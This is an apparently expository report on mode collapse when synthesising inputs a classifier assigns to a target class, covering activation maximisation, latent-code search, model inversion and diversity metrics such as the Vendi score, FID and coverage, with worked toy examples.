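# Mode collapse and diversity when generating inputs that a classifier assigns to a target class

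## How an input is synthesised for a chosen class

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich", "bell pepper" or "cinema". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Because the chain has a derivative, one can hold the weights fixed, pick a class, and calculate how each pixel should change to make the network respond more strongly to that class. Many small changes like this turn random noise into an image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class.

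Researchers synthesise images for a chosen class to find out what a network has learned, to train other networks when the original data are unavailable, and to test how much information about the training data can be extracted from a model. A common problem in all three uses is mode collapse, where the samples for one class cover only a few of the kinds of input that the class contains. For example, photographs of cinemas include both lit facades at night and rows of seats indoors, but ten runs of the procedure may all produce versions of the same facade. The causes lie in the details of the procedure, so the report covers those first.

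### Class scores and their gradients

The last layer of a classifier puts out one number per class, the logit. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means more evidence for its class. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If a_y(x) is the logit of class y for an image x, the probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(a_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x)),

where the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave the probabilities as they were, because only the differences between logits matter.

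Classifiers are usually trained using cross-entropy as the measure of error. For a single example, this is −log p(y|x), where y is the correct label. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average cross-entropy over many labelled images. Backpropagation finds the direction of each adjustment by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers, which gives the derivative of the error with respect to every weight in one pass.

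The same sweep can continue down to the pixels, which gives the gradient of a logit with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for every colour value in the image, or 150,528 entries for a colour image 224 pixels square. Each entry is the rate at which the logit would rise if that value increased slightly. For a linear classifier, a_y(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w for every image, but for a deep network it changes from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated it as the weight vector of a linear approximation that holds only near the current image. The procedure therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

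A method is designed to raise the class score, written s(x) from here on. This score can be the target class's logit or its log-probability, log p(y|x). The choice matters because the log-probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall.

### One run of activation maximisation

Activation maximisation changes an input by gradient ascent so that a chosen neuron or class output responds more strongly. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used it to see which tissue patterns a pathology classifier associates with each of its classes. They froze the weights of UNI, a large pre-trained network for microscope images of tissue, and trained a single linear layer on top of it with cross-entropy. One version of the classifier distinguishes nine kinds of colorectal tissue.

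A run starts from a random image. In the forward pass the network computes the logit of the chosen tissue class for that image, and a backward pass gives the gradient. The image then moves a small step uphill:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂s(x_t)/∂x_t,

where ε is the step size. The changed image goes through the network again, and so on, with the weights fixed throughout. Gustav and colleagues ran 8,192 such iterations, after which they consistently saw convergence. Other stopping rules are possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, mention stopping once the activation reaches a desired threshold or after a set number of steps.

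In this bare form the method tends to fail. Gradient ascent on the score alone often ends in high-frequency noise, and the survey shows an example: an image that the classifier CaffeNet labels "bell pepper" although no person would recognise a pepper in it. The space of possible images is so large that it holds any number of high-scoring pictures which resemble nothing in the world. Practically every method therefore subtracts a penalty R(x), the regulariser, which is large for implausible images. The general objective becomes

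maximise s(x) − R(x),

and each update follows the gradient of the score while moving against the gradient of the penalty:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ · ∂s(x_t)/∂x_t − ε₂ · ∂R(x_t)/∂x_t.

Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant λ. *SALVE* (2025) describes a current variant that starts from random noise, penalises both the squared norm and the total variation (the differences between neighbouring pixels), and applies small random transformations to the image at every step. Some restraints are not part of the formula. Gustav and colleagues, for instance, represented the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies instead of as separate pixels, to reduce high-frequency artefacts.

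For a linear score with the squared penalty, the gradient w − 2λx is zero only at x = w/(2λ), so every run ends at the same image, a scaled copy of the weights, regardless of where it starts. A deep network's score, however, can have many local maxima, and the starting image may determine which one a run reaches.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) also interprets the objective probabilistically, for a whole family of these methods. The regulariser acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible before the class is considered. If s(x) is log p(y|x) and R(x) is −log p(x), then by Bayes' rule s(x) − R(x) equals log p(x|y) plus a constant, where p(x|y) is the class-conditional distribution, the distribution of real inputs given the class. A perfect search would then return the most probable image of the class rather than a typical sample from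 it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes activation maximisation as "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of a distribution.

A high classifier score does not guarantee that an image is a good example of its class. Four pathologists labelled real tissue scans and images synthesised by Gustav and colleagues. Their agreement with one another (Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) was 0.75 on the real scans and 0.31 on the synthesised images.

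### Searching latent codes

Many methods search over something other than pixel values. A generator network turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trains together with a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. A denoiser is a network trained to restore a clean input from a noisy copy.

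With a generator G whose training is over, one can leave the pixels alone and look for a code z whose image scores highly. The objective becomes

maximise s(G(z)) − R(z).

The gradient now passes from the class score through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code, and only the code changes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this form for visualising neurons in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Their generator had learned, partly through GAN training, to rebuild photographs from a classifier's internal features. Their preferred code had 4,096 entries, compared with some 150,000 colour values in the image. They put a very light penalty on the code's magnitude (a weight of 0.005) and clipped each entry to a range computed from real images.

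The resulting pictures looked far more natural than those from pixel-by-pixel search, because this method searches only images the generator can produce. However, the researchers found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable its picture was. They chose the step size, the number of steps and the penalty weight by looking for the best images, so the quality of the published pictures depends partly on human selection.

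*Plug & Play Generative Networks*, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a denoiser to move towards plausible images without a hand-written regulariser. It relies on the known result that the difference between a denoiser's output and its input, divided by the variance of the noise, approximates the gradient of log p(x). The method works on latent codes as well as on pixels.

### The first experiments

Activation maximisation goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which used it to find what units in the second and third layers of a network respond to. First-layer units are easy to interpret because their response is linear, so the best input of a given norm is proportional to their weights. For the deeper units, Erhan and colleagues started with an image whose pixels were each drawn at random between 0 and 1, then followed the gradient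 to increase the unit's activation. They rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of real examples and stopped when the activation was barely increasing.

They repeated this from nine random starts per unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the peak activations were also similar. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's response is a highly non-convex function of the input and could have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the response of these units was close to having a single peak.

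They welcomed this result because one picture then seemed enough to characterise a unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, later cited the same finding as a shortcoming, because a neuron may respond to several distinct kinds of input, or facets, and a method that usually arrives at one picture will miss the others. They also found that, for some hidden neurons, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck converged on the same concept, something like a yellow dog.

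The 2009 result is narrower than its later use suggests, however, and cannot by itself establish that a class output of a large modern classifier has one dominant image. Erhan and colleagues studied hidden units, not class outputs, in networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. When they moved to 20-by-20-pixel patches, the search no longer converged on a single optimum. They suspected that the method had worked on the earlier data because the input distributions were simple.

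Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to class outputs. They said they were the first to use it on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, in their case 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The target was obvious because supervised training gave each class its own output in the last layer. They started every search from an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result. Because the starting image was always the same, repeating the search could not produce a different image of the class. They also noted that a single image could capture different aspects of a class's appearance at once. A method that fails to separate the facets of a class may therefore mix them in one image or repeat the same view across images.

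Evidence on random starts for class outputs came later. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the latent-code search from the same year and found that different starts often converged to the same mode. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the images varied in small ways, such as showing two flowers or three, but most tended to be close-ups against a green background. Randomly chosen training photographs of cardoons were more diverse. The comparison was made by eye, but it covers a setting that the 2009 experiment did not cover, with a class output, a large photographic dataset and a learned prior.

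### What each use asks of a set of images

How much such repetition matters depends on what the images are for. Feature visualisation uses synthesised inputs to learn what a neuron, channel or class output responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warns that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet. Understanding a "grocery store" output, for example, requires seeing both rows of produce and shopfronts, because the training photographs of that class include both. The ideal set of images for this purpose shows every facet, including rare ones, but need not match their proportions in the training data.

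The other uses both fall under model inversion, the use of a trained model to reconstruct inputs that resemble its training data. One is to produce synthetic training sets. In data-free knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" on images synthesised from the teacher, because the original training data are unavailable. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies this to networks that have lost accuracy after some of their weights were removed. Its synthetic images have dream-like textures, but its results suggest that photorealism is not strictly necessary for a student to learn from them. *PRISM* (2025), which deals with large-scale image datasets, has a stricter requirement that samples be both high in fidelity and diverse. Variety is useful here to the extent that it gives the student new information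 about the teacher, whereas a thousand near-copies of one image show the teacher's behaviour in only one small region of the input space.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model inversion attacks as attempts to reconstruct sensitive training data, or its representative features, from whatever information a model exposes. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), the first such attack, by Fredrikson and colleagues, searched the input space of a linear model to infer sensitive attributes such as genetic markers. Attacks on image classifiers now mostly train a GAN on similar public images, then search the GAN's latent codes for the image that the target model most confidently assigns to the chosen class.

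Success in that case means resemblance to the private data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes this as generating images semantically similar to the class identities in the training set. If each class is one person, a single good likeness may already do the harm, and varied images of someone else don't help the attacker. Variety matters when the attacker wants to recover the whole distribution behind a class, or particular training photographs that differ from the dominant view.

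## What counts as mode collapse and how diversity is measured

Ten nearly identical pictures are a failure only if the class itself is more varied than they are. A definition of mode collapse therefore needs a reference, and the obvious one is the class-conditional distribution p(x|y). One can write it as a mixture of facets,

p(x|y) = Σ_f π_f · p(x|y, f),

where π_f is the share of real inputs of class y that belong to facet f, and the shares add up to 1. If half of all cinema photographs showed facades and half showed interiors, each share would be 0.5. Let q(x) be the distribution of the samples that a method produces for the class. Mode collapse means that q puts almost all its weight on a few facets although p(x|y) spreads its weight over more. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, define it in much the same way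 for GANs, as a generator concentrating a large probability mass on a few modes of the true distribution.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, designed a privacy attack that explicitly targets p(x|y). They chose this target because a good security system might test a whole sequence of inputs for realism, and an attacker can pass such a test only with samples that vary as real ones do.

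The definition leaves some room for judgement. No class has an official list of facets, and dividing a class more finely will usually reveal more missing ones. It is also unclear how small a facet's share in q must be before the facet counts as lost. A set of nine cinema facades and one interior would be enough for feature visualisation, but perhaps not for a training set. If real photographs of cinemas had the same nine-to-one ratio, the set would match the class in this respect.

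### Four failures that share the name

In activation maximisation, the usual complaint is that separate runs end at nearly the same image. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, obtained similar close-ups of cardoons from different starting points. Each run searches independently, so nothing in the procedure discourages repeats. If the objective has one dominant peak, an optimiser that reaches it every time is working as intended.

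Repetition can also occur inside a single picture. A synthesised image for a bird class may contain a dozen heads and no complete bird. This kind of repetition has little to do with variety across runs, since ten such images could differ in colour, arrangement and species. Measures that compare whole images are not designed to detect repetition within one.

In the GAN literature, mode collapse usually means that a trained generator turns different noise vectors into similar images. According to *A Survey on Training Challenges in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Saad, O'Reilly and Rehmani, 2022), this happens when the generator finds a plausible image that the discriminator accepts as real, then keeps producing similar ones that the discriminator never learns to reject. The repetition is then built into the generator's weights, so drawing new noise does not remove it. For methods that search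 the latent codes of a trained generator, sampling random codes can show where the repetition comes from. If the random codes already give monotonous images, the cause is the generator. If they give varied images but the variety disappears once the search for a class begins, the cause is the objective or the search.

Finally, a set of images can contain every class but show little variety within each. Saad and colleagues call this intra-class mode collapse, and they call a loss of variety between classes inter-class mode collapse. Only the intra-class kind is relevant to images synthesised for a single chosen class, but some common measures detect only the inter-class kind. One of them has a classifier label the generated images and counts how many classes appear. Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to five types of GAN, which they had trained without labels on datasets with equal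 numbers of images per class. They found significant mode collapse in all five, and it became more apparent as they divided the data more finely. On LSUN, a large photographic dataset, the proportions looked fairly balanced with three classes, but with five classes some were nearly absent. Dividing a single class more finely could likewise reveal collapse that a count of classes misses.

The Inception Score similarly fails to measure diversity within a class. It is exp(H(y) − E[H(y|x)]), where H(y) is the entropy of the predicted labels over the whole set and H(y|x) is the entropy of the prediction for one image. If a classifier confidently labels every image "cinema", both entropies are close to zero and the score is about 1, whether the images are varied or identical. Santurkar and colleagues note that a model can obtain a high score even if it collapses to a single image. Strictly, the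 model would need to produce one image per class, because a single image gives the minimum score of 1.

### Comparing samples with one another

Some measures need only the generated images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a pre-trained network, takes the squared differences between their internal features at several layers, and adds these up with weights fitted to human judgements. Despite its name, it is a distance, so larger values mean that the images look less alike. The score for a set of samples is the average over all pairs. Distances between raw pixels would be a poor substitute, because moving an image by one pixel can produce a large pixel distance although nobody would notice the difference (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*).

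The multi-scale structural similarity index, MS-SSIM, compares two images without a neural network. It multiplies a term for brightness, a term for contrast and a term for structure. The contrast term, for example, is

(2σ_x σ_y + C) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C),

where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two images and C is a small constant that keeps the fraction stable. It equals 1 when the two contrasts are the same. The structure term measures how strongly corresponding pixels correlate. Contrast and structure enter at several resolutions, brightness only at the coarsest. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher average between images of one class means less diversity. Because the index compares pixels at the same position, however, ten copies of one facade at different places in the frame could pass for a varied set.

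An average over pairs can also hide duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) gives an example from chemistry, where average dissimilarity is the standard measure of variety among generated molecules. By that measure, a hidden Markov model was among the most diverse models tested, even though its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The Vendi Score ranked it as the least diverse.

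That measure, the Vendi score, starts from a similarity function k, which gives 1 for an item compared with itself. For n samples, one puts all the pairwise similarities into an n-by-n matrix K and computes the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n of K/n. These add up to 1, and none is negative so long as k is positive semidefinite. One can therefore treat them like probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

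Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i).

The result lies between 1 and n for non-negative similarities, and can be read as the effective number of different items in the set.

Suppose ten images have similarity 1 within a facet and 0 between facets. K then consists of blocks of ones, and the non-zero eigenvalues of K/n are the facets' shares of the set. If all ten images show the same facet, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1, the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. With five facades and five interiors, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2. With nine images of one facet and one of the other, the entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.325, and the score is about 1.38. The table adds two more cases and, for comparison, the average dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the mean of all entries in K.

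| How the ten images divide into facets | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All in one facet | 0 | 1 |
| Nine and one | 0.18 | 1.38 |
| Five and five | 0.50 | 2 |
| Five facets with two images each | 0.80 | 5 |
| Ten facets with one image each | 0.90 | 10 |

A set of five pairs of duplicates has half the Vendi score of a set of ten distinct items, but its average dissimilarity is only slightly lower.

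Whether 1.38 is the right score for the nine-and-one set depends on how much the single interior should count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score to (Σ_i λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)), where the order q is adjustable and q = 1 corresponds to the original. At order 0.1 the set scores about 1.90, so the interior counts almost fully. At infinite order the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or about 1.11, and the duplicates dominate. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for measuring duplication, along with a separate measure of quality.

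Similarities between real images are not simply 0 or 1, and what the score measures depends largely on the choice of k. Friedman and Dieng compared two choices on photographs of cats. With features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, the main components of variation corresponded to particular breeds. With raw pixels, they corresponded to broad differences in lightness and colour. In another test, two GANs that both produced all 1,000 classes of a dataset of composite digits scored 747 and 867, against 944 for the real data. The gap shows that counting classes is too crude. But because k compared the class probabilities that a classifier assigned to the images, the gap does not measure how many facets within each class the GANs had lost.

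### Comparing samples with real images

Other measures require a set of real images. The most popular, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of Inception features for the real images (r) and the synthetic ones (s), and treats each set as a Gaussian distribution:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^(1/2)).

A lower FID is better. Naeem and colleagues object that the single number merges fidelity, how closely samples resemble real images, with diversity. For example, with only one feature, FID reduces to (μ_r − μ_s)² + (σ_r − σ_s)². If real images are half facades, with the value −1, and half interiors, with the value +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A set of only perfect interiors has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, which gives an FID of 2. A set with equal numbers of facades and interiors also has an FID of about 2 if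 some distortion raises every value by 1.41.

Precision measures fidelity and recall measures diversity. In the version that Naeem and colleagues examined, each real image has a sphere around it in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere around a generated image, where each sphere reaches that image's k-th nearest generated neighbour.

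Outliers can inflate recall, which matters for synthesised inputs because they are often strange. An isolated sample gets a huge sphere because it is far from its neighbours, and that sphere may include real images that look nothing like the sample. When Naeem and colleagues added the worst outliers to a GAN's output, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms. They also simulated collapse by gradually moving samples from nine of ten equally common modes to the tenth, and recall did not reflect the loss until the tenth mode held 90% of the samples. They saw the same delay with images of handwritten digits as 0s replaced the other digits.

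They proposed density and coverage as replacements. Both use only the spheres around real images. Density is the average number of these spheres that contain a generated image, divided by k, so a generated image scores higher where real images are common. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. In the same tests, coverage fell gradually as the modes emptied, and outliers raised it by less than 2%. If half of the real images of cinemas show interiors and all the generated ones show facades, coverage can hardly exceed 0.5.

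Coverage depends heavily on the number of samples, however. For N real and M generated images from exactly the same distribution, Naeem and colleagues derived its expected value as

1 − [(N−1)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)…(M+N−k)].

With 10,000 real images, 10,000 generated images and k = 5, the expected coverage is 0.969. But a feature-visualisation experiment may produce only ten images per class. Compared against 1,000 real photographs, the formula then gives about 0.05, even if the ten images are drawn at random from the class. A coverage of 0.05 would therefore not indicate collapse, and the fair comparison is with the coverage of ten randomly chosen real photographs.

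Density can exceed 1, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) gives an example in which unusual real images inflate it. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

All the measures in this group also depend on the network that supplies the features. Naeem and colleagues evaluated spectrograms of generated spoken digits. Coverage was 0.020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, although the recordings included a variety of digits, and 0.653 with features from a randomly initialised network. For images synthesised from a classifier, it would be unwise to use that classifier's own features, because it may have learned to ignore the differences between facets.

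### Noise, uniform classes and the wrong class

Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score, and high scores on other measures of variety that don't use a reference set. Precision, density and coverage do use one, and should all be close to zero for noise, provided that the features separate noise from photographs. It makes more sense to reserve the term "mode collapse" for samples that are recognisable members of the class. Noise literally meets the definition, since it covers none of the facets of the class, but the diagnosis would be useless because more variety would not improve the images.

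The opposite difficulty arises when real members of a class are almost identical. When Friedman and Dieng scored the categories of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, pixel diversity was highest for categories like "aquarium fish", whose images vary in colour, brightness and orientation, and lowest for categories like "cockroach", where many images share a white background. Ten similar cockroach images may therefore be a faithful sample. Dividing the score of the generated images by the score of the real ones largely solves this problem. In their results, a GAN trained on bedrooms had a Vendi score of 8.76 against 8.99 for real bedrooms, or 97%. A diffusion model, which generates images by repeated denoising, scored 24.28 on ImageNet against 43.93 for the real images, or 55%. The bedroom model therefore had the lower raw score but came closer to the diversity of its real images.

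Sets of images with equal diversity scores can still differ in content. If the ten images for "cinema" show theatres, museums and shopfronts, their Vendi score may match that of real cinemas. Precision and density would reveal the error only if the reference set contained cinemas alone, because the images would fit in well among photographs of all classes. Wang and colleagues describe the extreme case for privacy attacks, using an objective with a weight on staying close to a general image prior. With a weight of zero, the attack returns a single best point. As the weight grows without limit, the attack ignores the classifier and samples from the prior. This gives the greatest diversity but, for a face recogniser, produces pictures of people in general instead of the target. They therefore assessed accuracy, realism and diversity separately.

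### A case where the most diverse output was the worst

Bing and Shao (2026) ran into this problem with text in *The Illusion of Control*. They studied language models that write reviews from a concept code, a vector representing attributes such as sentiment and cuisine. Small classifiers predict the attributes from the code. To request a particular kind of review, one can invert these classifiers by adjusting the code with gradient descent until they predict the desired labels. This closely resembles latent-code search for images, with a language model in place of the image generator.

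One study measured diversity with distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. It also reported perplexity, which is high when a separate language model predicts the text poorly. A small GPT-2 model without a regulariser had a distinct-2 of 0.50, the highest in the comparison, and a perplexity of 131.6. With a penalty on codes far from those seen in training, perplexity dropped to between 18 and 23, and distinct-2 fell to about 0.30 as the penalty grew. Accuracy on the requested attributes rose from about 44%, close to the chance level of 42.5%, to a peak of 58.7%.

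Bing and Shao attribute the high distinct-2 to nearly random word sequences, but the texts are somewhat more mixed. A language-model judge rated none of 20 unregularised outputs as fluent. It classed nine as repetition loops or jumbled words and characters, and the other 11 as degraded, mostly grammatical passages on unrelated subjects. One output repeated "class", "kids" and "special", much like an image filled with bird heads. The figures come from one small text model and do not transfer to images, but they show a diversity score falling while the output improves.

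Class accuracy can also mislead. In a simpler test with only positive and negative reviews, one outside classifier gave the unregularised output an accuracy of 91.6% and another gave it 50%, which is chance. The first classifier tended to label degraded text as positive. Perplexity showed the degradation, at 432 for this output compared with 17 for text that the model generated from the codes of real reviews.

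A diversity score therefore has to be read alongside a measure of realism and class accuracy, preferably from a classifier that the search did not optimise. Here distinct-2 fell from 0.50 to 0.30 while accuracy and perplexity both improved, and most of the lost diversity was noise. The same fall would suggest collapse if accuracy and perplexity had stayed the same.

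## Why maximising a class score returns the same pattern

Three ordinary features of activation maximisation are enough to make separate runs repeat one another, and one can set them out as an argument:

- Premise 1: The objective scores one image at a time.
- Premise 2: The average score of a set of images is therefore highest when every image sits at the maximum.
- Premise 3: Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak. Starting images from a narrow region tend to share a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to the same peak.
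- Conclusion: Separate runs for one class tend to return nearly the same image.

In symbols, let F(x) = s(x) − R(x) be the whole objective, the class score minus the penalty. The average for n images is

(F(x₁) + … + F(x_n)) / n.

Suppose we optimise ten images, x₁ to x₁₀, to maximise the average of F, the class score of each image. The gradient of this average with respect to x₁ depends only on x₁, so the other images don't affect how x₁ changes. The average is highest when every image attains the maximum of F. If only one possible image attains it, the best set of ten is ten copies of that image.

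A search that always found the highest point would therefore return the same result from any start. But gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak, so whether separate runs agree depends on where they start and on the shape of the objective.

### A linear classifier with two pixels

In a simple example, each image has only two pixels, x = (u, v). The target class has the logit w·x with w = (2, 0), and the only other class always has a logit of 0. The target logit is then 2u, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, which gives the target class a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−2u)). The second pixel, v, has no effect on p and represents anything in a picture that the classifier ignores.

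Suppose two runs start at (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the objective is the logit minus half the squared norm:

2u − (u² + v²)/2.

Its gradient is (2 − u, −v). With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the gap between u and 2 and shrinks v by a tenth, so both runs converge to (2, 0). They are at (1.30, 1.05) and (1.30, −1.05) after 10 steps, and at (1.99, 0.02) and (1.99, −0.02) after 50 steps.

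The penalty brought the runs together by removing the effect of their starting points. The logit's gradient is (2, 0) everywhere, so following it leaves v unchanged. Rescaling the image to a fixed norm after each step, as Erhan and colleagues did, would have the same effect as the penalty. With the norm held at 3, both runs would end at (3, 0).

Without the penalty, the logit has no maximum, so the runs need a stopping rule. If they stop when p reaches 0.99, at u = (log 99)/2 ≈ 2.30, they end at (2.30, 3) and (2.30, −3), exactly as far apart as they started. This is a poor sort of variety because it comes entirely from the starting noise rather than the class.

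### Logits and probabilities

Maximising the log-probability of the target class is the same as minimising its cross-entropy. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. The logit's gradient has a length of 2 throughout, so the gradient of log p shrinks from a length of 1 at the start, where p = 0.5, to 0.02 at p = 0.99. With a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, reaching a probability of 0.99 takes 12 steps when maximising the logit and about 255 when maximising the log-probability.

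Maximising p is even harder than maximising log p, because the gradient of p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. A classifier with 1,000 classes may give the target a probability of about 0.001 for the starting image, so the search begins with almost no gradient. Taking the logarithm removes the factor p, so the search slows only as p approaches 1.

With more than two classes, the choice also affects the direction of the step:

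∇ log p(y|x) = ∇a_y(x) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇a_j(x).

For three classes with logits a₁, a₂ and a₃ and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient of the first class's log probability is 0.33∇a₁ − 0.24∇a₂ − 0.09∇a₃. Part of each step therefore lowers the other two logits. This can matter for classes that look alike, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of two antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximises the logit of one will probably also activate the other strongly, and may not show what distinguishes them.

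Researchers disagree about which score gives better images. *Feature Visualization* reports better visual quality with logits. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability can be to make the other classes unlikely, without adding much evidence for the target. Another possible explanation in *Feature Visualization* is that softmax is hard to optimise through. If so, using log-probabilities should have helped, but they seemed no better than raw probabilities. The survey, by contrast, describes the gradient of the log-probability as well behaved and suggests that ill-conditioned optimisation may explain the poor results with plain probabilities. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) used a different score for its synthetic images because cross-entropy gave less natural results, "for unclear reasons".

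These judgements are about how single images look. The two-pixel example shows more clearly how the choice of score affects repetition. Replacing the logit with log p, while keeping the penalty, moves the peak from (2, 0) to about (0.52, 0). The classifier's probability there is 74%, compared with 98% at the old peak, because the class gradient shrinks as p rises and the penalty balances it sooner. Both runs still end at the same point, so in this case the choice of score changes which image the search returns but not whether separate runs agree.

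### Two facets of unequal size

The linear example has a single peak by construction. For a class with two facets, let x be a single number, with 70% of real members scattered around 3 and 30% around −3. The score is

s(x) = log(0.7 exp(−(x − 3)²/2) + 0.3 exp(−(x + 3)²/2)).

The score equals the logarithm of the class-conditional density up to a constant, so it represents an ideal case in which the classifier and the prior are both perfect. It has a peak of −0.36 at 3 and a lower one of −1.20 at −3.

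Ten copies of the higher peak have an average score of −0.36. If seven images are at 3 and three at −3, which matches the true proportions, the average drops to −0.61. Ten random members of the class would average about −1.11, since most lie some way from either peak. The random sample represents the class most faithfully but has the lowest average of the three sets.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen et al.) compares the repetitive cardoon images from latent-code search with the nine training photographs that most strongly activated the cardoon output. The two sets were similar in type and diversity. Ranking photographs involves no gradient or starting image, so selecting for a high score picks out a narrow part of the class even without a search.

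The premise about averages implies ten copies of one image only if the highest peak is unique. If each facet held half of the class, both peaks would be equally high, and any division of the images between them would give the same average. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs at random and training makes those with a high reward more likely. When several answers share the top reward, every distribution over them is optimal. Even with a tie, every image would sit exactly at one of the two peaks, with none of the variation around them.

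In reinforcement learning, where a whole distribution is free to change, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself. This is a weighted average, so moving probability from any output to a better one always raises it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the consequences in toy language models that choose each symbol based on the previous one. Across eight random base models, with a weak penalty on departures from the base model, an average of 99.6% of outputs were valid, but the entropy fell to 0.23, where 0 would mean a single output. The total variation distance from the target distribution, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, was 0.70, while another model of the same type achieved 0.36.

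An entropy term in the objective opposes this concentration. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with such a term, the best policy gives every output some probability, though possibly very little. The comparison with image synthesis is limited because reinforcement learning shifts probability between outputs directly, whereas activation maximisation changes one image at a time and can get stuck. These results support the premise about averages, but they cannot show that separate runs will reach the same peak.

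### Basins and starting points

In the two-facet example, the slope of the score is

s′(x) = −x + 3 tanh(3x + 0.42),

where 0.42 is half the logarithm of 0.7/0.3. The slope is zero very close to each of the two peaks and at the bottom of the valley between them, near x = −0.16. With small enough steps, every run that starts to the right of this point climbs to 3 and every run that starts to the left climbs to −3. The two basins meet there.

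If the starting points follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the boundary is about 3.2 standard deviations from the centre, and over 99.9% of the runs reach the larger facet. With a standard deviation of 1, the runs split about 56 to 44, so neither setting reproduces the true 70 to 30 split.

| Standard deviation of the starts | Runs that reach the larger facet | Runs that reach the smaller facet |
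|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |

A standard deviation of 0.30 happens to give the right proportions, but choosing it requires knowing them in advance. It also corrects only the proportions, because every run still ends at one of two points.

The boundary lies slightly to the left of zero because the larger facet has the larger basin, but this effect is weak. If the facets held 99% and 1% of the class, the boundary would move only to −0.86, and with a standard deviation of 1 for the starts, about 19% of runs would still end at the facet with 1% of the images. In this example, the distance between the starts and the boundary matters more than how common each facet is.

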